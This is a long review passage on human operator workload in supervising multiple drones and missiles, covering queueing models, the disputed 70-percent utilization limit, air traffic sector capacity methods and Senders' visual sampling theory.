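Vehicles can also shorten the operator's queue themselves. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) let simulated boats decide whether to join the queue or carry on without help, which queueing theorists call balking. In the classic version, a customer joins only if the service is worth more than the time it takes to get it. If help is worth 100 seconds of a drone's time and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the drone should join when the queue would have at most three interactions, including its own.

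A fixed rule of this kind does not account for what happens to a vehicle that goes without help. In the simulation, a boat that carried on alone failed with a probability of 0.9 if its battery was low, 0.4 if it was crossing a dangerous area and 0.2 if it was about to lose its connection. Fixing a failure took the operator longer than handling the original request would have. The boats learned by trial and error when to join the line, based on its length and their own condition.

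The boats' total idle time was up to 68 percent lower than when every boat joined the line and waited its turn. This reduction depends on the requests being ones that a boat can often handle alone. If all the requests had been about low batteries, nine out of ten boats that left the line would soon have come back with a bigger problem.

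## Operator busy time and the seventy-percent limit

Instead of running a detailed queueing simulation, designers can follow the rule of thumb that an operator should be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time. Nehme used this cap when he recommended four aircraft instead of five. The figure comes from studies of air traffic controllers and of people supervising missiles and drones. It is less clear why performance gets worse above 70 percent, or whether 70 percent is a real threshold.

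### Delays in air traffic control

Schmidt (1978) applied a queueing model to air traffic controllers, using simulations to measure how long their tasks took and comparing this with the time available. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) reports that he found the average delay rose rapidly as controllers went from being busy 65 percent of the time to 75 percent.

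Any queue with irregular arrivals behaves roughly this way. If requests arrive at random and take an average of 30 seconds, with some taking much longer, the mean wait in the simplest queueing model is 56 seconds at 65 percent utilization, 90 seconds at 75 percent and 170 seconds at 85 percent. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, but the curve has no sudden bend at 70 percent or any other level.

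A limit based on delay therefore depends on how long a wait is acceptable and how much requests vary in length. In this queue, the mean wait reaches 70 seconds when the operator is busy 70 percent of the time. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long at the same workload, and the operator could be busy 82 percent of the time before it reached 70 seconds.

### Late decisions and bad decisions

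A busy operator might do worse because drones have to wait for attention, but also because people may think less well when they feel rushed or have had little rest. Suppose an operator normally chooses a safe new route for a drone 95 percent of the time. If waiting is the only problem, the operator still chooses a safe route 95 percent of the time when busy, but some of the choices come too late. If being busy also impairs thinking, the operator makes more mistakes even for drones that did not have to wait.

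The right design change depends on which explanation is correct. Shorter interactions, or vehicles that can wait safely, would reduce the harm from queues. They would help less if the operator's judgement has deteriorated, in which case the operator may need a break or fewer decisions. Schmidt's finding is about delay, so it supports the queue explanation but is little evidence about deteriorating judgement.

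### Redirecting missiles in flight

The best-known evidence for the limit in supervisory control comes from Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight.

The missiles flew themselves. When an urgent target appeared, the operator had to decide which missile to send, based on factors such as remaining fuel and warhead type. One screen showed a map and the timing of each missile. The other had a table for comparing the missiles that could still change target, and a chat box for messages from superiors.

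With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that busy time above 70 percent was a valid predictor of a significant decline in performance, and suggested that planners could use this threshold to decide how many operators a system needs. They compared their result with studies in which air traffic controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. Because they tested only three numbers of missiles, the decline could have started anywhere above 12.

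The number of missiles each operator can supervise affects staffing. The Navy foresaw launching as many as 128 missiles in a single strike, according to Cummings and Guerlain in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. Supervising them all would take eight operators at 16 missiles each, or 11 operators at 12 each.

The drop in situation awareness suggests that queues were not the only problem, but this evidence is mixed. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) appears to describe the same experiment. People received questions through the chat box, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. Their response time was the measure of workload, and their accuracy was the measure of situation awareness. They answered more slowly with more missiles and more complex scenarios, but Cummings found no significant difference in situation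 awareness between workload levels. She thought the measure might be too insensitive, or that the chat box might be distracting people.

Many people kept answering chat messages while a missile urgently needed a new target, although the researchers had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Cummings classed people as fixated on chat if they were still responding to a message ten seconds after the alert. The fixated people had somewhat lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29), so some of the poor performance came from bad priorities. The overall score combined the speed and accuracy of decisions, which makes it hard to tell late decisions from bad ones.

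Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, also tested 8, 12 and 16 missiles, with 42 university students. They tried to validate earlier findings about how the number of missiles affects performance, but could not confirm the estimates. This counts against a fixed limit on missiles more than against a limit on busy time, because the same number of missiles may keep one group of operators busier than another.

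### The same figure in drone experiments

The 70 percent figure appeared again in a 2010 experiment by Cummings and others, in which operators worked with planning software to control several drones. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, cites three studies in support of the limit.

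These studies are not fully independent. Cummings led both the missile experiment and the 2010 drone experiment, and she supervised Hart's and Nehme's theses. Experiments that make people busier by giving them more requests also usually lengthen the queue, so a lower score does not show whether the busyness or the longer queue was responsible.

Nehme compared busy time with mission scores in his online experiment with five vehicles, allowing for differences between the three types of team and between the four parts of the ten-minute session. People busy 80 to 90 percent of the time scored significantly lower than those busy 40 to 50, 60 to 70 or 70 to 80 percent. Those busy 60 to 70 percent of the time also scored higher than those busy 70 to 80 percent.

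This pattern fits a limit of about 70 percent, but high busy time may be a sign of poor performance rather than its cause. Suppose two people each complete 12 camera searches in ten minutes. The first takes 25 seconds per search and is busy half the time, while the second takes 40 seconds and is busy 80 percent of the time. The second person is busier because they search more slowly, and they will probably fall behind as more vehicles arrive at their sites.

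Nehme chose 70 percent as the point where the delay curve in his simulation starts to rise, so the curve is not separate evidence for the limit.

### Errors without a queue

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two explanations. Their 28 participants, all students with no experience of air traffic control, had to keep simulated aircraft apart. Whenever an aircraft turned magenta, the participant chose whether it should slow down, speed up or keep its speed. One of these options was always safe. Choosing the wrong speed or choosing too late was an error.

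Each aircraft that needed a decision appeared only after the participant had dealt with the previous one, so decisions never queued. After a break of 8 to 30 seconds, participants worked continuously for between 75 seconds and four minutes. Lee and colleagues calculated utilization from the start of the latest break. After a 30-second break, for example, utilization was 33 percent after 15 seconds of work (15 seconds out of 45) and 50 percent after another 15 seconds. Utilization reached about 90 percent by the end of each period of work.

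Errors rose in a straight line with utilization:

probability of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilization.

This line gives error rates of 28 percent at 33 percent utilization, 33 percent at 70 percent, and 36 percent at 90 percent. The error rate rises by 1.4 percentage points between 60 and 70 percent utilization and by the same amount between 70 and 80 percent, so a limit of 70 percent would be arbitrary.

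The result suggests that people get slightly worse at a task as they work without a break, even when no other tasks are waiting. It does not conflict with Schmidt's finding, because Lee and colleagues removed the queue that makes delays rise steeply. Together, the two studies suggest that the sharp decline in performance comes mostly from tasks waiting in the queue, and that any decline in thinking is more gradual.

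The experiment is a limited test of the 70 percent rule. Utilization was low only when a participant had just had a break, and it averaged about 90 percent in every cycle of rest and work. Lee and colleagues therefore did not compare people who were moderately busy throughout a session with people who were very busy throughout. They also fitted a straight line without reporting whether a line with a bend would fit better.

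They point out that a single percentage does not show how the work is spread over time. An operator can be busy for 70 percent of 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for six, or by twice working for seven and resting for three. In their experiment the pattern made little difference. Average error rates were between 33 and 35 percent for all four lengths of break, and errors did not build up over sessions of up to 20 minutes. The pattern would matter more with a queue, because a long rush gives the queue more time to grow.

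### Too little to do

Queueing theory gives no reason to avoid very low utilization, since an idle operator can respond at once. Any harm from low utilization must come from people losing attention. Hart cites two studies of air traffic monitoring in which people became slower to notice conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. She also cites a study of American controllers that found a high percentage of planning and attention errors occurred when traffic was simple. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much time controllers spend in simple traffic. If they spend 80 percent of their time in it, 80 percent of errors would occur there even if errors were no more likely in simple traffic.

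Hart tested the effect of low workload by having three groups supervise a network of uncrewed vehicles for several hours, each with a different but low amount of required work. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, and an automated planner did much of the scheduling. The groups were busy for a similar share of the time, well above what the mission required, because people made extra work for themselves.

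Low workload did not necessarily reduce performance, although participants were distracted for most of the session and paid less attention as the hours passed. They did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Participants who paid more attention to the task generally performed better. Busier participants had better results in searching for and destroying targets, but their activity interfered with the automation's tracking.

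This makes a minimum busy time hard to justify. An operator who is busy 20 percent of the time may spend the rest of the time watching closely or reading a magazine, which would lead to very different responses in an emergency. Giving the operator more commands to enter would raise busy time, but in Hart's experiment extra intervention sometimes made the automation less effective.

Nehme's results do not show much about boredom either. People who were busy 30 to 40 percent of the time scored lower than those busy 60 to 70 percent of the time, but participants earned points by searching, which counted as busy time. Someone who searched less would be less busy and find fewer objects, however alert they were.

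Automation can also lower an operator's workload while leaving them less ready to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes an analysis of many earlier studies in which more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance. But when the automation failed, operators had poorer situation awareness and were worse at taking over. A low utilization figure calculated from routine work could therefore be falsely reassuring about emergencies.

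### Using spare time to improve performance

Spare time may be useful even when no vehicle is waiting. In the fan-out equation, the operator returns to each vehicle when its performance falls to the threshold. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) point out in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that an operator with spare time can return earlier and keep each vehicle's performance above it.

In their first experiment, 48 people searched simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. Some also had to find mines outdoors, and had 14 robots to direct instead of six. In this harder version, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported less mental effort. Each person in a pair directed at least 35 percent fewer robots than someone working alone.

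The pairs had more spare capacity but could make little use of it in this task. A pair found an average of 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for one person alone. The difference was small because the remaining mines became harder to find as the obvious ones disappeared. The experiment therefore did not show whether spare capacity improves performance.

In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, one operator could run ten robots at full capacity. Total performance was highest when the operator ran only five, leaving half this capacity unused, and sometimes gave them extra attention. In another simulation, two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after losing 20 percent of their performance to communication.

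The result depends heavily on how the simulated robots respond to attention. With the settings used, the performance of a robot at full fan-out rises to only 10 percent of its maximum and then falls back to zero, so extra attention can improve it greatly. The effect would be much smaller for the example drone if its performance falls steadily from 100 percent to zero over 600 seconds. Nine drones, each left for 240 seconds, perform at 80 percent on average while unattended. An operator with five drones could return to each after 120 seconds and raise this average to 90 percent, but the five would still do less work in total than the nine.

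Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions. Their work gives a reason to leave some time free, but it does not support a specific limit of 50 or 70 percent.

### What counts as busy

Utilization is attractive because software can calculate it during a mission. Donmez and colleagues use it as a stand-in for mental workload, which is much harder to observe. But software can record clicks and commands more easily than watching and thinking. An operator who studies a map for 20 seconds, decides that no drone needs help, and touches nothing may appear idle.

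Nehme had this problem when people chose new destinations for their vehicles. The software recorded when a person began to enter the change, but the records did not always show how long they had spent deciding, especially if they had dealt with another vehicle in between. Nehme therefore left these decisions out of his measured busy time. For the simulation, he estimated their length from uninterrupted cases and included them, and the simulated operator's utilization approached 100 percent at about nine identical aircraft.

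Other models count monitoring as work. The Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* describes a method for estimating US air traffic controllers' workload that assumes every aircraft crossing a controller's airspace needs some monitoring. In the drone example (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds), interactions with each drone take up 11 percent of the operator's time. If the operator also monitors each drone for two seconds in every 30, its share rises to nearly 18 percent, and a 70 percent limit allows three drones instead of six.

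But designers who count these glances should not keep the same limit if the studies behind it did not count them. An operator whose recorded busy time is 70 percent may already spend most of the remaining time watching the screens. The limit is useful only if designers measure busy time the same way as the experiments that produced it.

Busy time may also be a poor guide to how hard people feel they are working. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. The pilots had to reroute two or four drones around each temporary no-fly zone that appeared. The researchers looked for the measurements that best predicted whether a pilot's workload ratings would be high or low.

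Chandarana and colleagues could model four kinds of rating. The time until a pilot sent the first new route was among the best predictors for all four, the number of routes sent for three, and the total time spent changing routes for none. They note that the time to the first new route includes the time a pilot needs to reorient, which may be demanding even though it produces no commands. The models were right in only 64 to 76 percent of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. The pilots also spoke their commands to a researcher who operated the controls, so their workload may differ from that of someone working alone.

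Research on air traffic controllers has not produced an agreed limit either. *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the "red line" between acceptable workload and overload as difficult to quantify. In the study, 17 controllers worked in simulated sections of airspace, including some they were not qualified to control. In the unfamiliar sections, they rated their situation awareness lower and were less confident that they could keep up the work for a normal shift. The study did not measure busy time, but it suggests that a limit that suits an experienced operator may be too high for someone new to the area or the vehicles.

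### Six drones or seven

Each drone in the example needs 30 seconds of attention in every 270, so six drones keep the operator busy 67 percent of the time and seven would take 78 percent. The seventy-percent limit therefore allows six drones, compared with nine under the original fan-out equation.

In the finite-source queue model, one operator can supervise slightly more drones, because a drone that is already waiting makes no new requests. With seven drones, the operator is busy 69 percent of the time and the mean wait is 34 seconds. With eight, these figures rise to 76 percent and 44 seconds, so the seventy-percent limit now allows seven drones.

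Moving the limit by five percentage points changes the result by at most one drone. At 70 or 75 percent, simple division allows six drones and the queue model allows seven. At 65 percent, they allow five and six. An error in the interaction time matters more. If each interaction includes ten seconds of thought that the software did not record, the true interaction time is 40 seconds, and a 70 percent limit allows only four drones by division or five by the queue model.

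The queue also shows a weakness in using busy time to measure safety. Busy time can fall because vehicles are getting worse service. Four of the example drones keep an operator busy 44 percent of the time if each one gets help immediately. If the operator takes 50 seconds to notice each request, the drones make requests less often and busy time drops to 37.5 percent. A designer who looked only at busy time would conclude that the inattentive operator could handle more drones.

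## How air traffic control sets the capacity of a sector

Air traffic authorities have to decide in advance how many aircraft a controller or small team can handle. When forecast traffic exceeds that number, managers can delay flights or bring in more controllers. Drone researchers have used evidence from this work, and its methods could help set limits for drone operators if the two jobs are similar enough.

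A sector is a block of airspace with its own controller or team. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) counts more than 750 sectors in the US for traffic cruising between airports, and some are 60 times larger than others. An aircraft usually crosses a sector in less than 15 minutes. A lead controller watches the radar screen and talks to pilots, and an associate may handle flight plans and help organize the traffic. When traffic is light, one controller may run several combined sectors.

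Draft guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, describes two ways authorities express a sector's capacity (*Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity*, 2026). An entry count limits how many aircraft may enter in a given period, usually an hour, and an occupancy count limits how many may be inside at once. If 60 aircraft enter each hour and each stays for ten minutes, an average of ten are inside. The occupancy count is the closer equivalent of an operator's span of control.

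### The 36-second rule

From 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) based its cap, called the monitor alert parameter, on the average time aircraft spent in the sector:

cap = average time in the sector / 36 seconds.

For a sector that takes ten minutes to cross, this gives 600/36 = 16.7, which the table in FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) rounds to 17. The cap stopped rising at 18 aircraft, however long they stayed in the sector. Local staff could raise or lower it by up to three, or by more if traffic managers and controllers agreed.

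The formula has the same form as the activity-time version of fan-out, with 36 seconds as the interaction time, and it also leaves no time in reserve.

It is unclear how well anyone measured the 36 seconds. ICAO assumes that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in 15 minutes, and divides 900 seconds by 25 to get 36. At a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), Vern Payne, who answered questions about the US method, said the figure came from observers sitting behind controllers with stopwatches. If it came from the 25-aircraft limit instead, it only restates that limit and is not independent evidence of how long the work takes.

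Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, found that the rule worked for most sectors but overestimated the capacity of very small and very large ones. Aircraft in small sectors come into conflict more often, and in large sectors routine monitoring builds up. Their fuller model adds both kinds of work:

G = b + tN/T + rN/P + cN²/Q.

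G is the share of time the controllers are busy, N is the number of aircraft and b is background work. Each aircraft takes t seconds to hand over between sectors and spends T seconds in this one. It also needs r seconds of recurring work, such as monitoring, every P seconds. The last term is the work of preventing conflicts, where Q is the sector's volume and c depends on the aircraft's speeds, the required separation and the time needed to resolve a conflict. Capacity is the largest N that keeps G within a safe limit.

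Conflict work grows with the square of traffic because each additional aircraft could conflict with every other one. Welch and colleagues set b at 10 percent and P at 600 seconds, and their best fit gave 14 seconds for t and 9 for r. With these values, ten aircraft in the ten-minute sector keep the controllers busy 48 percent of the time, excluding conflict work. If conflicts take another 10 percent, the total is 58 percent. Doubling the traffic to 20 aircraft would then quadruple conflict work to 40 percent and raise the total to 127 percent.

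Welch and colleagues fitted the model to peak traffic on 9,170 sector-days, far more data than any drone experiment has produced. But quite different divisions of the work among tasks fitted almost equally well. Along one range of good fits, average capacity changed by only 2 percent while the estimated conflict work fell by 34 percent. The model is therefore better at predicting capacity than at identifying which task keeps controllers busy. Managers also use the caps to decide when to restrict traffic, so the caps may have influenced the peaks.

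### Adding up seconds of work

In 2018 the FAA replaced the 36-second rule. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old formula did not account for differences in complexity between sectors or cover combined sectors. The FAA developed the new method with MITRE, which runs a federally funded research centre for the agency.

The Transportation Research Board had reviewed an earlier MITRE model of the same kind. It reconstructs past traffic from flight records and gives a fixed time to each event that requires the lead controller to do something:

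| Event | Controller's time |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft enters the sector | 17.4 seconds |
| Aircraft leaves the sector | 14.0 seconds |
| Aircraft climbs or descends | 14.6 seconds |
| Two aircraft need separating | 27.6 seconds |
| Aircraft arrives at an airport without full radar service | 52.3 seconds |
| Aircraft diverts | 75.0 seconds |

Monitoring adds up to 0.8 seconds for every minute an aircraft is in the sector. The model totals all the work over a rolling 15-minute period.

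Suppose 15 aircraft enter the ten-minute sector in 15 minutes and cruise straight through. Each takes 31.4 seconds of the controller's time for entry and exit and up to 8 seconds for monitoring, so the total is 591 seconds. If five of them also climb or descend, and two pairs need separating, the total rises to 719 seconds, or 22 percent more work for the same number of aircraft.

The FAA also used this model to estimate staffing. At first, the agency assumed that a sector needed an associate once the lead controller had more than 600 seconds of work in 15 minutes. Under that rule, one controller could handle the simpler traffic alone but needed an associate for the more complex traffic.

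### Where the task times came from

The Transportation Research Board's committee, whose members included the drone researcher Mary Cummings, thought the model was a marked improvement on counting aircraft. The committee was much more critical of the task times, none of which came from observing controllers at work or in experiments.

MITRE calculated most task times by breaking tasks into small actions, such as pressing a key, speaking a syllable or looking at a point on the screen, and adding up a standard time for each. For most delays, experts watched replays of traffic and estimated how long the work would take. The committee thought the first method better suited to equipment not yet in use, whereas controllers can be observed at work every day.

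The only check against measured times used experiments that the FAA had run for other purposes. Controllers took 187 milliseconds per syllable, compared with 150 in the model, and 542 milliseconds for each look at the screen, compared with 500. The committee describes the modelled times as 10 to 20 percent too short, although its own figures show that controllers took 247 milliseconds per keystroke, less than the 280 in the model. These checks covered small actions and could not show how long a controller needs to think of a solution.

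The staffing estimates were also weak because the model left out the associate's tasks. MITRE asked experts how much extra work different kinds of traffic created. It then converted their answers into the number of controllers needed using fuzzy logic, which calculates with categories such as "low" and "high". The committee said this added "little more than spurious precision".

MITRE compared the results with staffing records from 20 control centres. The older method of counting aircraft had given estimates 17 to 70 percent higher than the number of controllers the centres used. The fuzzy-logic version's estimates were closer, ranging from 11 percent lower to 26 percent higher. But the model was meant to test whether existing staffing was right, so agreement with the records does not show that the model is accurate. Asking facility managers whether the estimates looked reasonable had the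 same problem.

### Current practice in the US and Europe

Under the current US rule, in the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, each sector's starting value comes from the workload-based model, and local staff can adjust it, for example during storms. The value triggers action but does not forbid additional aircraft. Staff look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours, so they have time to respond.

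ICAO's guidance on the newer method sets a threshold of 90 percent, or 810 seconds of work in 15 minutes. It recommends estimating task times from field observation and simulations with real controllers, as the committee had wanted. Analysts then sort the sector's traffic by complexity, give each type an alert value and average the values, weighted by how often each type occurs. In ICAO's example, the most common type has a value of 19 aircraft and occurs 41 percent of the time, so it contributes 7.8 to the average. Adding the contributions of the seven other types gives 20 aircraft.

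The alert values come from the highest traffic counts observed for each type. The limit is therefore based on traffic that controllers have handled, but a sector that has never been very busy may get a value below its real capacity.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, uses a computer simulation called CAPAN. In *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, Russo explains that a simulated flight generates tasks as it crosses each sector. For example, controllers in two sectors handle the first and last radio calls from an Airbus flying from Athens to Milan and check its path for conflicts. Those in the second sector also clear it to descend and verify its altitude. At least two working controllers from each unit help adjust the simulation until it is realistic.

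A sector reaches capacity when a controller has 42 minutes of recorded work in an hour, or 70 percent of the time. The other 30 percent is for recovery and for work the simulation does not record, such as generally monitoring the screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at the figure by adjusting early simulations alongside exercises with real controllers. According to ICAO, analysts normally average 25 runs with varied entry times and aircraft performance, then fit a curve relating traffic to workload. If the simulated traffic is light, the curve is nearly straight and may give too high a capacity, because the sector has not been tested with heavy traffic.

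Brazil uses a simpler formula for the number of aircraft one controller can handle at once:

N = φT/(ητ).

φ is the share of the controller's time available for planning how to keep aircraft apart, usually 60 percent with radar or similar surveillance and 40 percent without. T is the time an aircraft spends in the sector, η is the number of radio exchanges with each aircraft and τ is their average length. With six exchanges of nine seconds, each aircraft takes 54 seconds.

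The rules give very different capacities for the same ten-minute sector. The two middle rows below use the 2010 US task times for the more complex traffic, which total 48 seconds per aircraft with monitoring and 40 without.

| Rule | Work per aircraft | Usable time | Entries per hour | Aircraft at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US rule until 2018 | 36 seconds | 100% | 100 | 16.7 |
| Task times, 90% threshold | 48 seconds | 90% | 68 | 11.3 |
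| Task times, 70% threshold | 40 seconds | 70% | 63 | 10.5 |
| Brazilian formula | 54 seconds | 60% | 40 | 6.7 |

The European threshold of 70 percent is closer to the 90 percent threshold than it looks because it leaves general monitoring out of the recorded work. If monitoring counted towards the 70 percent, the sector could hold only 8.8 aircraft.

Payne attributed the high US threshold to automation, which relieves controllers of routine duties and leaves them more time to keep aircraft apart. Automation could justify a smaller allowance for unrecorded work, but it is a weaker reason for keeping less time free for emergencies.

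### Dynamic density

Dynamic density is a measure of traffic complexity that changes from minute to minute. A typical version is a weighted sum of features such as the number of aircraft, how many are changing altitude and how many are close together. Suppose each aircraft scores one point, each altitude change adds one and each converging pair adds three. Twelve aircraft cruising on separate paths score 12, while eight aircraft with four altitude changes and two converging pairs score 18.

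The weights are difficult to choose. Researchers usually compare scores with controllers' own ratings, which may reflect individual skill as well as traffic. In experiments that the Transportation Research Board describes, controllers rated the complexity of traffic from 1 to 7. MITRE later ran the same traffic through its task-load model. The ratings tended to rise with the model's estimates, which predicted them better than the number of aircraft did. This suggests that the model ranked the traffic by difficulty roughly correctly, but not that its totals in seconds were correct.

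Earlier attempts to improve on a simple count of aircraft had mixed results. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes Hurst and Rose's study of 47 radar sectors, in which observers rated how busy controllers looked. The ratings were related to peak traffic but not to calculated measures of load. Bruce and colleagues later studied 65 sectors and found a relationship between traffic complexity and controllers' activity. In both studies, a controller silently solving a difficult problem might have appeared idle.

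### Controllers change how they work

All these rules use a time per aircraft or per task, but that time depends on how busy the controller is. According to the National Research Council, Sperandio showed in 1971 that controllers responded to an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. They may also drop less important tasks, ask a colleague for help, increase the spacing between aircraft, or hold some aircraft outside the sector.

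Workload therefore does not rise in proportion to traffic. If a controller in the ten-minute sector cuts the work per aircraft from 48 seconds to 40, then 68 aircraft an hour take up 75 percent of the controller's time instead of 90. Times measured in light traffic may make the sector's capacity look too low, while times measured in heavy traffic may make it look too high, because the controller may already be using every available shortcut and be unable to work faster if traffic surges further.

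Controllers can also do some tasks at the same time, such as talking to a pilot while scanning the radar screen, but they cannot easily talk while listening to another controller. The model that the Transportation Research Board reviewed adds up every task as if controllers did them one after another, and the board's committee wanted MITRE to test how much this assumption mattered.

### How far drone operators resemble controllers

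A controller can handle 15 aircraft partly because each has a pilot. The pilot flies the aircraft, watches its systems and calls the controller if something goes wrong. Drone autopilots do much of the flying, but the operator may still have to notice faults and interpret what the cameras show. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the vehicles' waiting time. A capacity based on aircraft whose pilots report problems would therefore be too high for drones that do not report theirs.

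Controllers also know most of their traffic in advance, because airlines file routes and fly similar schedules every day. A delivery company's drones could be just as predictable. A military drone may start with a planned route, but a new threat or target can change the plan within seconds, so a forecast made two hours ahead would miss much of the operator's work.

The most important difference is that air traffic managers can reduce demand. They can hold aircraft on the ground, send them around a crowded sector, or split the sector between two teams. Splitting requires controllers to coordinate across the new boundary and leaves them less time to understand each aircraft's situation. Even so, a sector's limit can be fairly close to what controllers can handle, because managers can keep traffic below it.

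An adversary has good reason to create demand when the operator is busiest. Suppose a drone operator receives 15 requests over 15 minutes, and each takes 40 seconds to handle. The requests occupy 67 percent of the operator's time, and if they arrive evenly, none has to wait. If an attack causes all 15 to arrive within three minutes, the operator is still busy for 67 percent of the 15 minutes, but the last request waits more than six minutes.

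The limits do not transfer to drones, since a limit of 18 aircraft with pilots is little guide to how many drones without pilots someone could manage. The limits also often apply to a team of two, and they depend on a clear standard of acceptable performance, the minimum distance between aircraft, which drone operators often lack an equivalent for. The conflict term matters for drones that share airspace closely, but could be left out for drones that fly far apart.

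Adding up work by event is more useful. Six of the example drones (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds) need about 20 interactions in 15 minutes, or 600 seconds of work. If two new threat areas each require 90 seconds of replanning, the total rises to 780 seconds, or 87 percent of the 15 minutes. A fixed limit of six drones would stay the same despite the extra work, but an alert set at 70 percent, or 630 seconds, would go off. The designer would have to measure these times with operators at several levels of workload, or the sum would have the same weakness as the early US model.

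An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. Handing two of the six drones to a colleague would cut the work to 580 seconds, but the handover takes time too. In the US model, a routine handover takes 14 seconds for the controller giving up an aircraft and 17 for the one accepting it. The colleague also needs spare time, which is unlikely if the same attack has affected every operator's drones.

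## Models of how operators share out their attention

An operator often has to look at a vehicle's display before noticing that something is wrong. Fan-out and queueing models mostly count the time an operator spends on requests, whereas attention-sampling models predict where the operator looks and how often. Researchers first developed attention-sampling models for pilots and other people who watch several dials at once.

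### Two looks per cycle

In 1964 the American psychologist John Senders applied a theorem from communications engineering to people who watch dials. An observer needs at least two readings per cycle of a continuously changing signal's highest frequency to reconstruct the signal. Someone who looked at a steadily swinging pointer only once per cycle would always see it in the same place and might conclude that it was not moving.

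Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out the theory in full. A signal's highest frequency is its bandwidth, W, in cycles per second (hertz), so a dial needs 2W looks per second. The length of each look, D, depends on how precisely the observer has to read the dial:

D = K × log₂(A/E) + C.

A is the typical size of the pointer's movements, E is the error the observer can accept, and C is the time needed to move the eyes and take the shortest possible look. Halving the acceptable error adds K seconds.

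A dial takes up a share 2W × D of the observer's time, and the shares of all the dials cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose an observer watches four dials and each look takes 0.4 seconds:

| Bandwidth | Looks needed per second | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 hertz | 0.16 | 6% |
| 0.16 hertz | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0.32 hertz | 0.64 | 26% |
| 0.64 hertz | 1.28 | 51% |
| All four | 2.40 | 96% |

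The observer can just keep up. A fifth dial, as slow as the slowest of these, would raise the total to 102 percent.

This limit has the same form as fan-out. A dial that needs a half-second look every five seconds takes up a tenth of the observer's time, so one person can watch ten. The example drone (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds) takes up a ninth of the operator's time, so one person can run nine. Neither limit accounts for two dials or drones needing attention at once, which is why Senders and his co-authors also proposed treating attention as a queue.

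### How well bandwidth predicts eye movements

Senders tested the theory on five undergraduates, who watched four dials with the bandwidths in the table for an hour a day over 30 days. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the number of looks per second followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, with a correlation of 0.98. The line is fairly close to the predicted 2W.

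Five high-school students later watched six dials, and their looks per second at each dial followed the line 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the fastest dial (0.48 hertz) about 0.47 times a second, half as often as the theory predicts, and at the slowest (0.03 hertz) about 0.20 times a second, more than three times as often as it predicts. The correlation was 0.99, even higher than before, but this is weak evidence for the theory's prediction because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope.

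Senders thought the students might have looked at the slow dials so often because they forgot the readings. People can also see how fast a pointer is moving, and an observer who uses this information needs only one look per cycle. But that does not explain why the two experiments gave such different slopes.

The observers' task also differed from the one in the theory. They only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit, not reconstruct its movement. Senders and colleagues acknowledged in 1966 that the first results fitted the theory partly because all the pointers moved over the same range and had the same limits.

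### Looking again sooner when a reading is near its limit

Someone watching for a limit should look again sooner if the last reading was close to it. Suppose a pointer moves around zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the limit is 20 degrees. If the observer last saw it at Y, its expected position after t seconds is ρY, with a standard deviation of

10 × √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between readings t seconds apart. As time passes, ρ falls, so the old reading becomes less informative and the range of likely positions widens.

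If ρ = e^(−t/10) and the observer accepts a 1 percent chance that the pointer is past the limit, the observer can wait 6.7 seconds before looking again after a reading of zero, but only 1.3 seconds after a reading of 10 degrees. Similarly, an operator might go some time without checking a drone on the middle of its route but soon look again at one drifting towards a no-fly zone.

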